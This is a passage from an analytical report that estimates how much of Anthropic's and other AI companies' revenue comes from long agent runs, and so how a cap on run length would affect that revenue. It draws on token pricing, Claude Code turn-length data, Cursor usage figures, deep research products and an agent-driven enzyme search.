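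The number of extra steps a new agent needs depends on the work. In the billing migration, each new agent may need only the list of modules and the page of conventions. But an agent that takes over a half-finished search for a bug may have to repeat much of the search. In that case the short runs would cost the customer more than the long one, and the customer might reasonably decide that the same fix wasn't worth the higher price.

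So for work that customers still want done, revenue follows the volume of work much more closely than the length of the runs. Short jobs that were never part of a longer task can also produce large bills. If a company had Opus 5.5 read a million invoices, with 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output for each, the bill would be $14,000. That is as much as for about 3,500 of the hundred-step runs, though no call would last more than a few seconds.

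### When longer runs bring in more

The comparison would change if the scaffold let the context grow much larger. Opus 5.5 accepts up to a million tokens, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token however full the context is. A run of 500 steps could therefore keep its whole transcript, but it would cost about $60 even with caching, because the model would read hundreds of thousands of tokens at each of the later steps. If the scaffold instead wrote a summary and started a new context every 100 steps, the run would cost about $20. Both count as a single run under the definition used for a cap. The customer can save about $40 by changing a setting in the scaffold, and has good reason to do so unless the full transcript makes the agent noticeably better.

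Long pauses also raise the cost of a long run. If the agent waits ten minutes for a set of tests near the end of the 100 steps, the five-minute cache expires. Storing the 200,000 tokens again costs $1.00, whereas reading them from the cache would have cost $0.04. The hour-long cache avoids this but adds $0.60 to the whole run.

A bigger threat to revenue under a cap is that short jobs may not need an expensive model. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which it sells for "long-horizon agentic work", and $0.10 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which it sells for high-volume jobs such as sorting and extracting data. Opus 5.5 is 40 times as expensive as Haiku. Processing the million invoices with Haiku would cost $350.

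A customer who has to split a long task may notice that some pieces are easy. If three of the five short runs used Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs half as much as Opus, the bill would fall by about 30%. But customers can also save this way without a cap, because an agent in a long run can pass easy subtasks to a cheaper model. The revenue at risk is only what customers currently overpay because they haven't separated out the easy work.

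Anthropic also halves the token price for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests at once, such as a set of invoices to process, and wait for the results. It doesn't offer this discount on its hosted agents, which need the result of one step before they can choose the next. Work that customers could split into independent requests would therefore bring in less revenue per token as a batch than through a hosted agent.

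Customers can pay twice the normal price to have Opus 5.5 produce output up to 2.5 times as fast. Under an eight-hour time cap, some customers would presumably pay this to finish a job before the limit, and Anthropic would earn more from the task than it does now. Faster output wouldn't help much when the agent spends most of its time waiting for tests to finish.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue follows usage

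These calculations are relevant to most of Anthropic's business. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned $26.3 billion (79% of revenue) from customers who pay by usage and $6.9 billion (21%) from subscriptions, according to Sacra, which used Anthropic's amended prospectus. In passages of the original prospectus quoted by Financial Express, Anthropic calls its main business model "pay-for-intelligence" and says it expects usage to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future".

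As with OpenAI's product lines, this split doesn't separate agents from other uses. A company that uses the API to translate product descriptions pays by the token without using an agent, while some subscribers leave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working in the background. The split does show that about four-fifths of revenue would rise or fall with the volume of work if a cap changed how customers used the models.

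Spending is very uneven across users. People on Claude Enterprise who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). $75 would pay for about 19 of the hundred-step runs on Opus 5.5 or 38 on Sonnet, which is one or two each working day. A few of these people could still be running agents for days, but the typical office user can't be at these prices.

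Coders spend far more on AI than other employees. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, spoke to large American companies and found that many of the technically advanced ones spend well under $2,000 a year on AI per employee, with most of the heavier spending in engineering and data science. If a company spent an average of $1,000 a year per employee, and the tenth of its staff in those departments accounted for 80% of the total, it would spend about $670 a month on each of them and about $19 on everyone else.

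The revenue is similarly concentrated among customers. Sacra reports that in the year to September, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, averaging about $2.2 million each. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A cap's effect on revenue could therefore depend heavily on how a few large buyers use agents. Some of these buyers may be software companies that resell Claude inside their own products and whose customers decide how long the agents run.

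Most of this revenue isn't under contract for long. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter alone. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". If a cap made agents less useful, customers could cut their spending within months. But existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so a cap might cost Anthropic more by slowing this growth than by driving some customers away.

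### What price cuts do to revenue

Revenue also depends on token prices, which have been falling. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. At the old prices and the same usage, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. The true loss was probably smaller, since the lower prices must have led some customers to use the models more.

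The effect is likely to be larger in the fourth quarter, because Opus 5.5 only went on sale in September. Rijo quotes a claim in the prospectus that the model cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. List prices for input and output fell by only 20%, but the price of cache reads fell by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens.

This favours long runs. At the Opus 5 prices in an October version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, the hundred-step run would have cost $7.45 with caching, and the five short runs $3.45 before any notes. Opus 5.5 makes the long run 47% cheaper and the short runs 31% cheaper, even if it needs as many tokens. Anthropic's claim of 40% falls between the two.

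The change also reduces the revenue Anthropic would lose per task under a cap. Breaking up the run would have removed $4.00 of revenue with Opus 5, compared with $1.60 now, before counting the cost of notes and repeated work. If the price of cached text keeps falling faster than other prices, the length of a run will affect the bill even less.

### Why flat subscriptions fit long runs badly

Someone who chats with an AI model has to read the answers and think of new questions, which limits how much they can use in a month, but an agent running in the background doesn't have this limit. At list prices, an agent that did a hundred-step run on Opus 5.5 every hour, day and night, would use about $2,900 of tokens in a month, over 14 times the price of the most expensive Max plan. Anthropic's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but a subscriber running such an agent could still easily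 cost the company more than they pay.

Anthropic ran into this problem in the summer of 2025. It said some customers were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", and one had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan (quoted in Willison, 2025). It introduced weekly limits from 28 August, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature*, 2025).

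Most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, then the mid-priced model, and 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits devs call foul*. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet allowance was enough to run at least one agent nonstop and a second part of the time. The Opus allowance would have covered one 24-hour run.

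These limits capped total use, so a subscriber who used up the allowance in hundreds of ten-minute sessions would have had to stop at the same point as one who used it in a single run. Anthropic had no commercial objection to long runs themselves, and told subscribers it planned to support them "through other options in the future". Hosted agents with token and session charges look like one of those options, though customers pay for everything they use.

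GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, had a similar problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. Its plans used to include a monthly allowance of "premium requests". Counting requests works reasonably well when each one is a short question, but poorly when a single request can start an agent that makes hundreds of model calls. On 1 June 2026, GitHub moved every Copilot plan to monthly credits (GitHub, 2026). It deducts credits for input, output and cached tokens at each model's API price, and customers on paid plans can buy more.

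Before the change, Microsoft temporarily stopped accepting new customers for several Copilot plans because usage had grown so quickly that the fixed prices were unsustainable, according to Neowin's *It's official* (2026). It isn't clear how much of that growth came from long runs, since a programmer who starts fifty short agent jobs a day can also cost more than the subscription brings in.

Large companies have moved in the same direction. Willison argues in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that both companies began charging business customers API prices in spring 2026, after years of steep discounts, because coding agents had become valuable enough for customers to pay those prices. Rolfes expects subscriptions to disappear. If he is right, less of the revenue from long runs will be hidden inside flat fees, and more will vary with the amount of work.

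Usage billing passes the risk of an expensive run to the customer. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of the cost. The most extreme story is in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), where a consultant claims that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. This is hard to believe without more detail. Anthropic's revenue averaged less than $4 billion a month in the second quarter, so this one client would have accounted for about an eighth of a month's revenue. At $4 an hour per agent, the client would have needed about 170,000 agents working around the clock.

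Smaller surprises must be common, though, and the obvious defence is a spending limit that stops an agent when its budget runs out. Customers who set one have already limited how long their agents can run, at least on expensive models. A legal cap on run length would cost Anthropic nothing on runs that those budgets would have ended before the cap did.

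## Dividing coding revenue among autocomplete, interactive work and long runs

Software is where customers are most likely to be paying for long runs already. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through the company's API. Almost half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Code also suits unattended work because an agent can run tests to check whether a change works. But AI companies also earn coding revenue from people who rarely leave an agent alone for more than a minute, and the published figures combine that revenue with revenue from long runs.

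### Three ways to write code with a model

Programmers use AI models in three ways that differ in who acts, for how long, and who checks the result.

| Mode | Who acts | How long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The programmer types and the model suggests the next lines | Moments | The programmer, before accepting |
| Interactive work | An agent edits files and runs commands on request | Seconds to minutes | The programmer, during the work or just after |
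| Long run | An agent working alone | An hour or more | Tests during the run, a person at the end |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, trace autocomplete to GitHub Copilot, which launched in June 2022 and suggested code as people typed. The code editor Cursor works similarly. Pressing Tab completes the current line, and pressing it again moves to the next likely edit, according to Sacra. Agents that programmers supervise became common in early 2025, and agents that finish coding tasks on their own followed a few months later.

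An agent that works unattended for fifteen minutes doesn't fit neatly into any of the three modes. This section counts it as interactive work because no plausible time cap would affect it. Supervision also varies within each mode. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They watched for mistakes instead of approving each step, so a person is often still supervising their "autonomous" sessions.

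### What the coding products earn

Anthropic has published a run rate for Claude Code at least three times. It was over $200 million in July 2025, two months after the general release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). In December it was over $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. By 12 February 2026 it was over $2.5 billion, according to an announcement quoted in Willison (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* puts the whole company's run rate at $14 billion in the same month.

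| Date | Claude Code run rate | Whole company | Basis for the Claude Code figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over $0.2bn | – | Company |
| December 2025 | Over $1bn | About $9bn | Company |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5bn | $14bn | Company |
| October 2026 | $14bn to $22bn | $80bn | Extrapolation |

The range in the last row comes from two calculations. Anthropic's run rate passed $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, according to announcements listed in Willison (2026), and Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion at the end of October. If Claude Code kept its February share of about 18%, it now brings in $14 billion a year. If it instead kept supplying somewhere between 25% and 30% of Anthropic's growth, as it did in the first six weeks of 2026, it now brings in $19 billion to $22 billion. Neither calculation allows for a change in what customers buy, so the range could easily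 be wrong.

Run rates also overstate the year's revenue from a product growing this quickly. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage revenue by 13 and adding 12 times monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quotes. At the end of 2025, Claude Code accounted for more than a tenth of Anthropic's run rate. But if Claude Code's run rate rose steadily between the published figures, it would have brought in only about $0.3 billion during the year, or 7% of the nearly $4.6 billion in company revenue reported in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

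Only part of Claude Code revenue comes from autonomous agents, because people use the product for ten-second questions about error messages as well as weekend-long rewrites. Many subscribers also use the same plan for ordinary chat, so Anthropic has to decide how much of a $100 plan to count as Claude Code revenue. A different rule would give a different total.

Cursor's early revenue is easier to interpret. Its run rate was about $100 million at the end of 2024, from roughly 360,000 mostly individual programmers, according to Sacra's *Cursor bets on developer augmentation*, and $200 million by March 2025. These are outside estimates. The first is equivalent to $23 a month per customer, so most must have been on the cheapest plan, which was $20. In March 2025, 2.5 times as many people used Cursor's Tab completion as used its agents, according to InfoQ (2026). A coding product could therefore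 earn $200 million a year at that time even though its agents had fewer users than its autocomplete.

The Decoder reports that Cursor's run rate had reached $500 million by June 2025. Cursor paid some of that money to Anthropic, whose models it uses, so adding the two companies' revenues counts that part twice.

The proportions among Cursor's users have since reversed. *The third era of AI software development*, by Cursor co-founder Truell (2026), describes a move from Tab to agents, and InfoQ reports that by April there were two agent users for every Tab user. InfoQ says the agent users run "autonomous agents", but the earlier count was of people using any agents, so the later one probably includes programmers who watch an agent edit a single file. One person can also use both features, and a user count treats someone who tries an agent once the same as someone who runs ten all day.

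Even an exact revenue figure for GitHub Copilot would not help much in separating the three modes. In 2022, as Demirer and colleagues point out, the subscription offered only autocomplete, so all of its revenue belonged to that mode. By 2025 the same subscription also covered an agent in the editor and another that worked in the cloud. OpenAI's Codex revenue is similarly hard to divide, because a programmer can work through a task with Codex step by step or hand over the whole job, and the same subscription fee covers both.

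Cognition, a smaller company, sells an agent called Devin mainly for unattended work, so long runs probably make up more of its revenue than of Cursor's or GitHub's. Cognition is unlikely to change the overall division of coding revenue much. Devin, Google's Jules and Cursor's cloud agents together accounted for less than 10% of autonomous-agent activity in public code on GitHub, according to Demirer and colleagues, though companies that keep their code private may use Devin more than this suggests.

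### How long the runs last

The best public evidence on run length is Anthropic's February study, which measured "turns" in interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. This is very close to the definition of a run used here.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests the fall occurred because the number of users doubled within weeks and because people came back from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

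Fewer than one run in a thousand lasts an hour, but long runs can account for a much larger share of revenue than of runs. Suppose 999 runs average 100 seconds each and one lasts three hours. The long run is 0.1% of the runs but about 10% of the agent's working time, and also about 10% of the bill if cost is proportional to time.

A rough estimate for Claude Code requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. One common choice for durations is a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the run length follows a bell curve. With a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 42 minutes (2,520 seconds), the spread of the curve is

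σ = ln(2,520 / 45) / 3.09 ≈ 1.30

where 3.09 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 99.9th percentile. The mean run is then about 105 seconds, and one run in roughly 2,600 lasts more than an hour.

Long runs' share of cost depends on how quickly cost rises with run length. Without caching or summaries, cost rises roughly with the square of a run's duration, but most real bills are much closer to proportional to duration.

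| How runs are weighted | Share of runs over 1 hour | Share of runs over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each run counts once | 0.04% | Almost nothing |
| By time | 2% | 0.01% |
| By time squared | 22% | 0.9% |

The estimate is very sensitive to the longest runs. If the 99.9th percentile has doubled since January to 84 minutes while the median has stayed the same, runs over an hour would account for 9% of working time instead of 2%. A doubling is quite possible, because models have improved a good deal since January, and Anthropic concluded even in February that they could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Two points are also too few to determine whether the real distribution has a fatter tail than a lognormal. If it does, long runs would account for more of the cost.

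There are also reasons to expect errors in the other direction. An agent that spends forty minutes waiting for a test suite runs for a long time but produces a small bill. Harder tasks also don't always lead to longer runs, because Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to let the user choose between approaches.

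The study covers only interactive sessions, which is the larger gap in the evidence. It would miss an agent scheduled to start at midnight, or one that a company builds on the API. Anthropic could not reliably connect separate API requests into sessions, so it could not measure run length for those customers. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses independent data on Claude Code and defines a turn in much the same way, as a stretch of work between human inputs. But it concentrates on the top percentile, so it shows what ambitious users do but is a poor guide to what most of the money pays for.

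Anthropic later studied about 400,000 interactive sessions from 235,000 people and reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A programmer can generate a large bill in that time from short runs alone. If Claude worked for all 20 hours in runs of 105 seconds, it would complete nearly 700 runs a week, though the true number would be lower because people spend part of the time reading and typing.

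### Parallel runs

Heavy users also increase their spending by running several agents at once. Cursor found that the most engaged 10% of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Of that group, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

The two-thirds figure gives a loose ceiling on the share of tokens used in long runs. If the top tenth used all their tokens in runs of an hour or more, and nobody else had such runs, the share would be about 65%. The real share must be much lower, because people who keep starting new chats are presumably using many separate, shorter runs. Eight agents that each work for fifteen minutes do two hours of work in total, but a one-hour cap on run length would not affect any of them.

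The same confusion arises with much larger projects. Sacra describes a biology project at Anthropic in which about 950 agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours, an average of about 221,000 tokens per agent. In the bug-fixing example from the previous section, where each step adds 2,000 tokens, this would cover about 110 steps if the count excludes text the model reread, and only about 14 if it includes that text. At a hundred steps an hour, the average agent would have worked for between nine minutes and a little over an hour, far less than the project's 21 hours.

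One agent may have coordinated the others for the whole 21 hours. If so, it would count as a long run, and a cap would require replacing it with a script, a series of shorter coordinators or a person. But the agents it directed would still produce most of the tokens, and so most of the revenue from a paying customer.

Parallel work also distorts Anthropic's measurements of interactive sessions. When Claude splits a job among subagents (helper agents it starts itself), the turn gets shorter but may not use fewer tokens, so some expensive turns look short. Cursor reports that 81% of its power users used subagents on one day in June, compared with 15% of users in the middle of the range.

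Even products designed for unattended work don't always produce long runs. Cursor also looked at its cloud agents, which work on remote machines while the programmer does something else. About a third of one-turn conversations led to a pull request (a proposal to add the agent's changes to the main code), compared with over four in five conversations with 12 or more turns. People accepted 67% of the proposals from one-turn conversations and 59% of those from the longest ones, so roughly 22% of one-turn conversations and at least 47% of the longest ones ended in accepted code. Longer conversations may do better partly because people keep talking to an agent only when the work is going well. Even so, a successful cloud-agent job often involves a dozen human messages, each of which starts a new run.

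### What programmers get from each mode

Demirer and colleagues come closest to measuring each mode's results separately. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and combined public records of their work with private Microsoft data on who used Copilot. For other tools, they looked for traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they used the date a programmer first changed such a file as the date of adoption.

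They matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared the two from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. Going back a year avoids comparing adopters with people who were quietly using AI too, but anything else that changed over the year could affect the results. To check for this, they applied the method to two non-AI coding tools and found very small effects.

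Commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%, or 2.8 times the original number. Autonomous agents contributed 0.4 times the original number, which is about 14% of the new total.

This 14% isn't the share of long runs, because Demirer and colleagues separate interactive from autonomous agents by how closely the programmer supervises them, a boundary they acknowledge has become blurred. A cloud agent that fixes a typo in three minutes counts as autonomous. The 14% isn't a share of spending either, since one commit may cost a hundred times as much as another. The data also come from 2025, when autonomous agents were new. Adopting one was associated with about a fivefold increase in the use of interactive agents. If adoption caused that increase, customers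 who start to delegate whole tasks will spend more on short sessions too.

The gains shrank at every later stage of production. With all three kinds of tool, programmers worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install. Completion accounted for about 10 percentage points of the increase in releases and interactive agents for about 20, leaving no visible contribution from autonomous agents. This may be partly because the method identifies autonomous agents' contribution from the commits and pull requests they write. Releases are also rare, and the estimate excludes most programmers in the study because they had none before adoption.

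Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern as a bottleneck. Someone still has to review code, combine it with other people's work and decide what to release, and more code can't replace that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, where values below 1 mean that each is of limited use without the other. In their model, if an AI system supplied unlimited code while people worked no harder than before, output at the next stage would grow by a factor of at most

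(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1)) = (1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here σ is the elasticity of 0.25 (a different σ from the one for run lengths), and θ is the percentage by which output at that stage rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output by only 26%.

Customers pay for tokens whether or not the code is released, so an AI company could earn a lot from long runs that produce few releases. But customers who notice this will want to spend less or spend the money elsewhere. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises looking for where people spend too much of their time, which may well be review instead of coding. The study's result is less certain for large businesses because the researchers could not observe software that companies build for their own use.

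### A low and a high estimate

To estimate the share of coding revenue from runs of an hour or more, we need to combine interactive sessions with the unattended work that the Claude Code study left out. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions in its API sample and found that 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so at least 27% of actions probably had no person involved. Counting actions is better than counting runs for this estimate, because longer runs contribute more actions. However, only about half of the actions were software engineering.

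Autonomous agents wrote 35% of the pull requests that Cursor's own engineers merged, according to InfoQ. A company that sells coding agents probably uses them more than its customers do, although some customers may have caught up by now.

The low estimate assumes that unattended agents account for 27% of agent spending on code and that 5% of this goes to runs over an hour. For interactive sessions, it uses the 2% from the table, which assumes that cost is proportional to time. Together these put long runs at about 3% of agent spending on code. The high estimate assumes that unattended agents account for half of agent spending and that half of this goes to long runs. For interactive sessions, it uses 22%, which assumes that cost rises with the square of time. This brings the total to about 36%.

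Cursor has two agent users for every user of Tab, its autocomplete feature. If each user brought in the same revenue, autocomplete would account for a third of Cursor's revenue. If editor subscriptions like Cursor's provide a quarter of all coding revenue, autocomplete would account for about 8% of the total. Its share could be as low as 1% if revenue is proportional to tokens used, because suggesting a line of code uses very few.

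| Share of coding revenue | Low estimate for long runs | High estimate for long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 8% | 1% |
| Interactive work and short unattended runs | 89% | 63% |
| Runs of an hour or more | 3% | 36% |

If long runs account for 3% to 36% of Claude Code's revenue, they bring in $75 million to $900 million a year at its February run rate of $2.5 billion. The true figure is probably nearer the low end. The high estimate assumes customers pay for every long run in the most wasteful way, which is unlikely given the falling price of cached text and the use of summarising scaffolds. Token counts also overstate the revenue from long runs on flat subscriptions. However, the 3% figure describes early 2026 at best. If the longest interactive runs have doubled in length since then and unattended work has also grown, around 10% seems a reasonable guess for the end of the year.

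All these figures use a threshold of one hour, and an eight-hour cap would affect less revenue. In interactive sessions, runs over eight hours account for less than 1% of cost, even when weighted by the square of time. No comparable measurement exists for unattended agents, which account for almost all the uncertainty about the effect of an eight-hour cap.

Coding revenue could be divided quite differently in companies' projections for 2030. Interactive work needs a person, and people who already use Claude Code for 20 hours a week can't do much more than double that. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. If coding is to help pay for Anthropic's computing commitments, the growth has to come from new users, higher spending per hour, or agents that work unattended.

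Someone who expects mostly the last of these should expect the share of unattended work to rise well above today's level, but the runs won't necessarily be long. Cursor's heaviest users already spend far more than everyone else, and they seem to do it largely by starting more agents at once. If other programmers start working this way, coding revenue could grow several times over while most runs still finish within an hour.

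## Valuing research products that start each run without memory

Research is a good candidate for long runs, because a literature review or a search through a large database can take a person weeks. The research jobs that AI companies' agents do vary widely in size. A customer can order a cited report that an agent finishes within minutes, while Anthropic has had hundreds of agents search a biological database for most of a day.

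### How a deep research product works

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity use the name "deep research" for an agent that searches the web and writes a report with citations. Anthropic calls its version Research. Suppose a packaging company asks one of these products which European countries plan to tax plastic film. The agent may first ask whether to include taxes that parliaments are still debating. It then breaks the job into smaller questions, searches for answers to each, and reads the most promising pages. What it reads can change the plan. If it reads that one country has postponed its tax, it has to look for the new date. When it has enough material or reaches a limit on searches, it writes the report and stops.

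During the run, the scaffold keeps adding to the text the model reads. Most of this text has no use once the report is finished.

| Stage | What the agent holds during the run | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | The question and the customer's answers | The conversation |
| Plan | A list of smaller questions | At most, the report's headings |
| Search and read | Text from every page, useful or not | Links to the cited pages |
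| Revise the plan | Reasons for dropping or adding a search | Little or nothing |
| Write | Drafts and notes | The report |

The customer can ask a follow-up question because the software can send the conversation and the report back to the model. But a colleague who asks about plastic film next month gets an agent that starts without either and has to read the same pages again. The companies' chat products also offer memory features that store facts about a user, such as their job or preferred format. These features save some typing, but an agent can research plastic taxes well without them.

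These runs are far too short for a time cap to affect. When these products launched in late 2024 and 2025, Perplexity advertised runs of 2 to 4 minutes, OpenAI 5 to 30 minutes, and Anthropic up to 45 minutes. Even if the longest runs now take four times as long, they would finish in three hours.

Prices are harder to compare because customers usually buy a subscription rather than individual reports. OpenAI at first offered deep research only on its $200-a-month plan, Google included it in a $20 plan, and Perplexity gave everyone a few free reports a day. Revenue from research products is therefore mixed with revenue from ordinary chat. OpenAI's forecasts did not list it separately, and neither did Anthropic's split between usage and subscriptions.

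A report might cost about $2.50 to produce at API prices. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps, each adding 5,000 tokens of web text and notes, and writes 25,000 tokens in total. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, caching the text costs $1.00, rereading it costs $0.78, output costs $0.50 and 20 searches cost $0.20. If each step takes 20 seconds, the run lasts 13 minutes. An eight-hour run at that pace would take 1,440 steps, enough for 36 reports.

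### Whether more time makes research better

A time cap could still matter if much longer runs would produce much better reports, but at least one kind of error doesn't seem to come from a lack of time. In a post on Anthropic's website, Luebbert describes a test in which research agents, including Claude and GPT, had to retrieve sequence data from the NCBI Virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team gave the agents a dedicated retrieval tool.

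The test covered data retrieval, so it doesn't measure how often a deep research report misrepresents a web page. But many research jobs involve retrieving the right records, and an agent that queries a database wrongly is unlikely to correct the mistake just by running longer.

Planning can also be quick. The Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents built at Stanford, designs molecules for possible use in medicine. The agents did the core planning in one to two hours of discussion, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*. The whole design process took a few days, compared with weeks or months for a human researcher. The planning would fit within almost any time cap, but it's unclear from the article whether an agent had to run continuously for the remaining days.

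### A search with 949 sessions

Anthropic's enzyme search, the biology project from the previous section, looks at first like a much better example of research that needs a long run. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results from a biology group that Anthropic formed that spring. In a single brief, the group asked Claude to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents had to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.

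*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's preprint. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention and used 215.6 million tokens across 949 sessions. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with it, and wrote 19 reports for people to review. One report described a known type of enzyme beside a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

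According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic said an expert would need weeks or months to find the enzymes and choose which to examine closely. Much of the time saved seems to come from the number of agents. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software sorts sequences by features researchers choose in advance, so it misses oddities they didn't anticipate. An expert can notice oddities but can't read the whole database. Hundreds of agents can cover more of it, even if each reads only a small part.

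The totals also limit how long a typical agent can have worked. If the agents had worked one at a time, the average session would have lasted about 82 seconds. If several worked at once, the average is 82 seconds multiplied by the number working simultaneously. It would reach an hour with 44 agents working at once, and eight hours only with about 350.

Token use also suggests that sessions were short. Under the previous section's assumptions, the average agent worked for between nine minutes and a little over an hour, not counting any time spent waiting for analyses to finish.

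A few sessions could have been much longer than the average, and the previous section left open whether one agent coordinated the others for the whole 21 hours. Constantin's description makes this less likely. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. A shared task list could coordinate a search like this without any agent running the whole time.

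The discovery itself seems to have been a short job that probably didn't take an agent most of a day. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a supervising agent sent another agent to examine a stretch of DNA next to an unusual group of the enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text and noticed the repeats, which were not in its brief. It counted them, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems, searched the literature and wrote its report.

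If most sessions began with an empty context and worked from written tasks, they count as separate runs, and an eight-hour cap would hardly affect the search. A stricter regulator might treat the whole search as one run because no person intervened, but even then the search would need only two hand-offs, after eight hours and after sixteen.

The search would also have earned little as a commercial job. At Opus 5.5 prices, its 215.6 million tokens would cost about $4,300 if all were output, $860 if all were new input, and $43 if all were cached text. The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, which may cost several times as much. Even so, if a few thousand dollars buys weeks of an expert's work, Anthropic would need a great many customers running such searches to earn billions from them.

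It is uncertain how many would want to, because nobody yet knows what this discovery is worth. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, and the team had not shown that the enzyme is active. Goel (2026) points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that scientists had already found the enzyme in a virus. The array and the partner gene beside it were new. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and said they deserved further investigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

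### The Copenhagen group's account

A few days after the announcement, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen disputed how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work.

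According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, the biologist, Mestre, said his group had studied the enzyme system and related molecules for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. The group had not published its findings. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had partly drawn on his group's work, and he worried that information from the research could be used to train later models.

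Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' input, and that its biology team had no access to such records. The lack of earlier published work doesn't answer Mestre, since his work was unpublished. The claim about training does, if correct, but outsiders can't easily check it.

The session records offer some support for Anthropic. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude identified the system by looking directly at the DNA, and they connect this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This makes it plausible that the agent did notice the pattern, though something learned in training could still have made the agents more likely to look in the right place.

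If Mestre's suspicion is right, the search is weaker evidence of what agents can discover in a day, and customers should expect less from their own searches. The estimate of session length would stay the same. His group's experience is also an example of how research customers already use AI. Anthropic's models contributed to three years of the four-year project, while the scientists kept track of the overall question. A cap would not have stopped them working this way.

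### Six days on one research question

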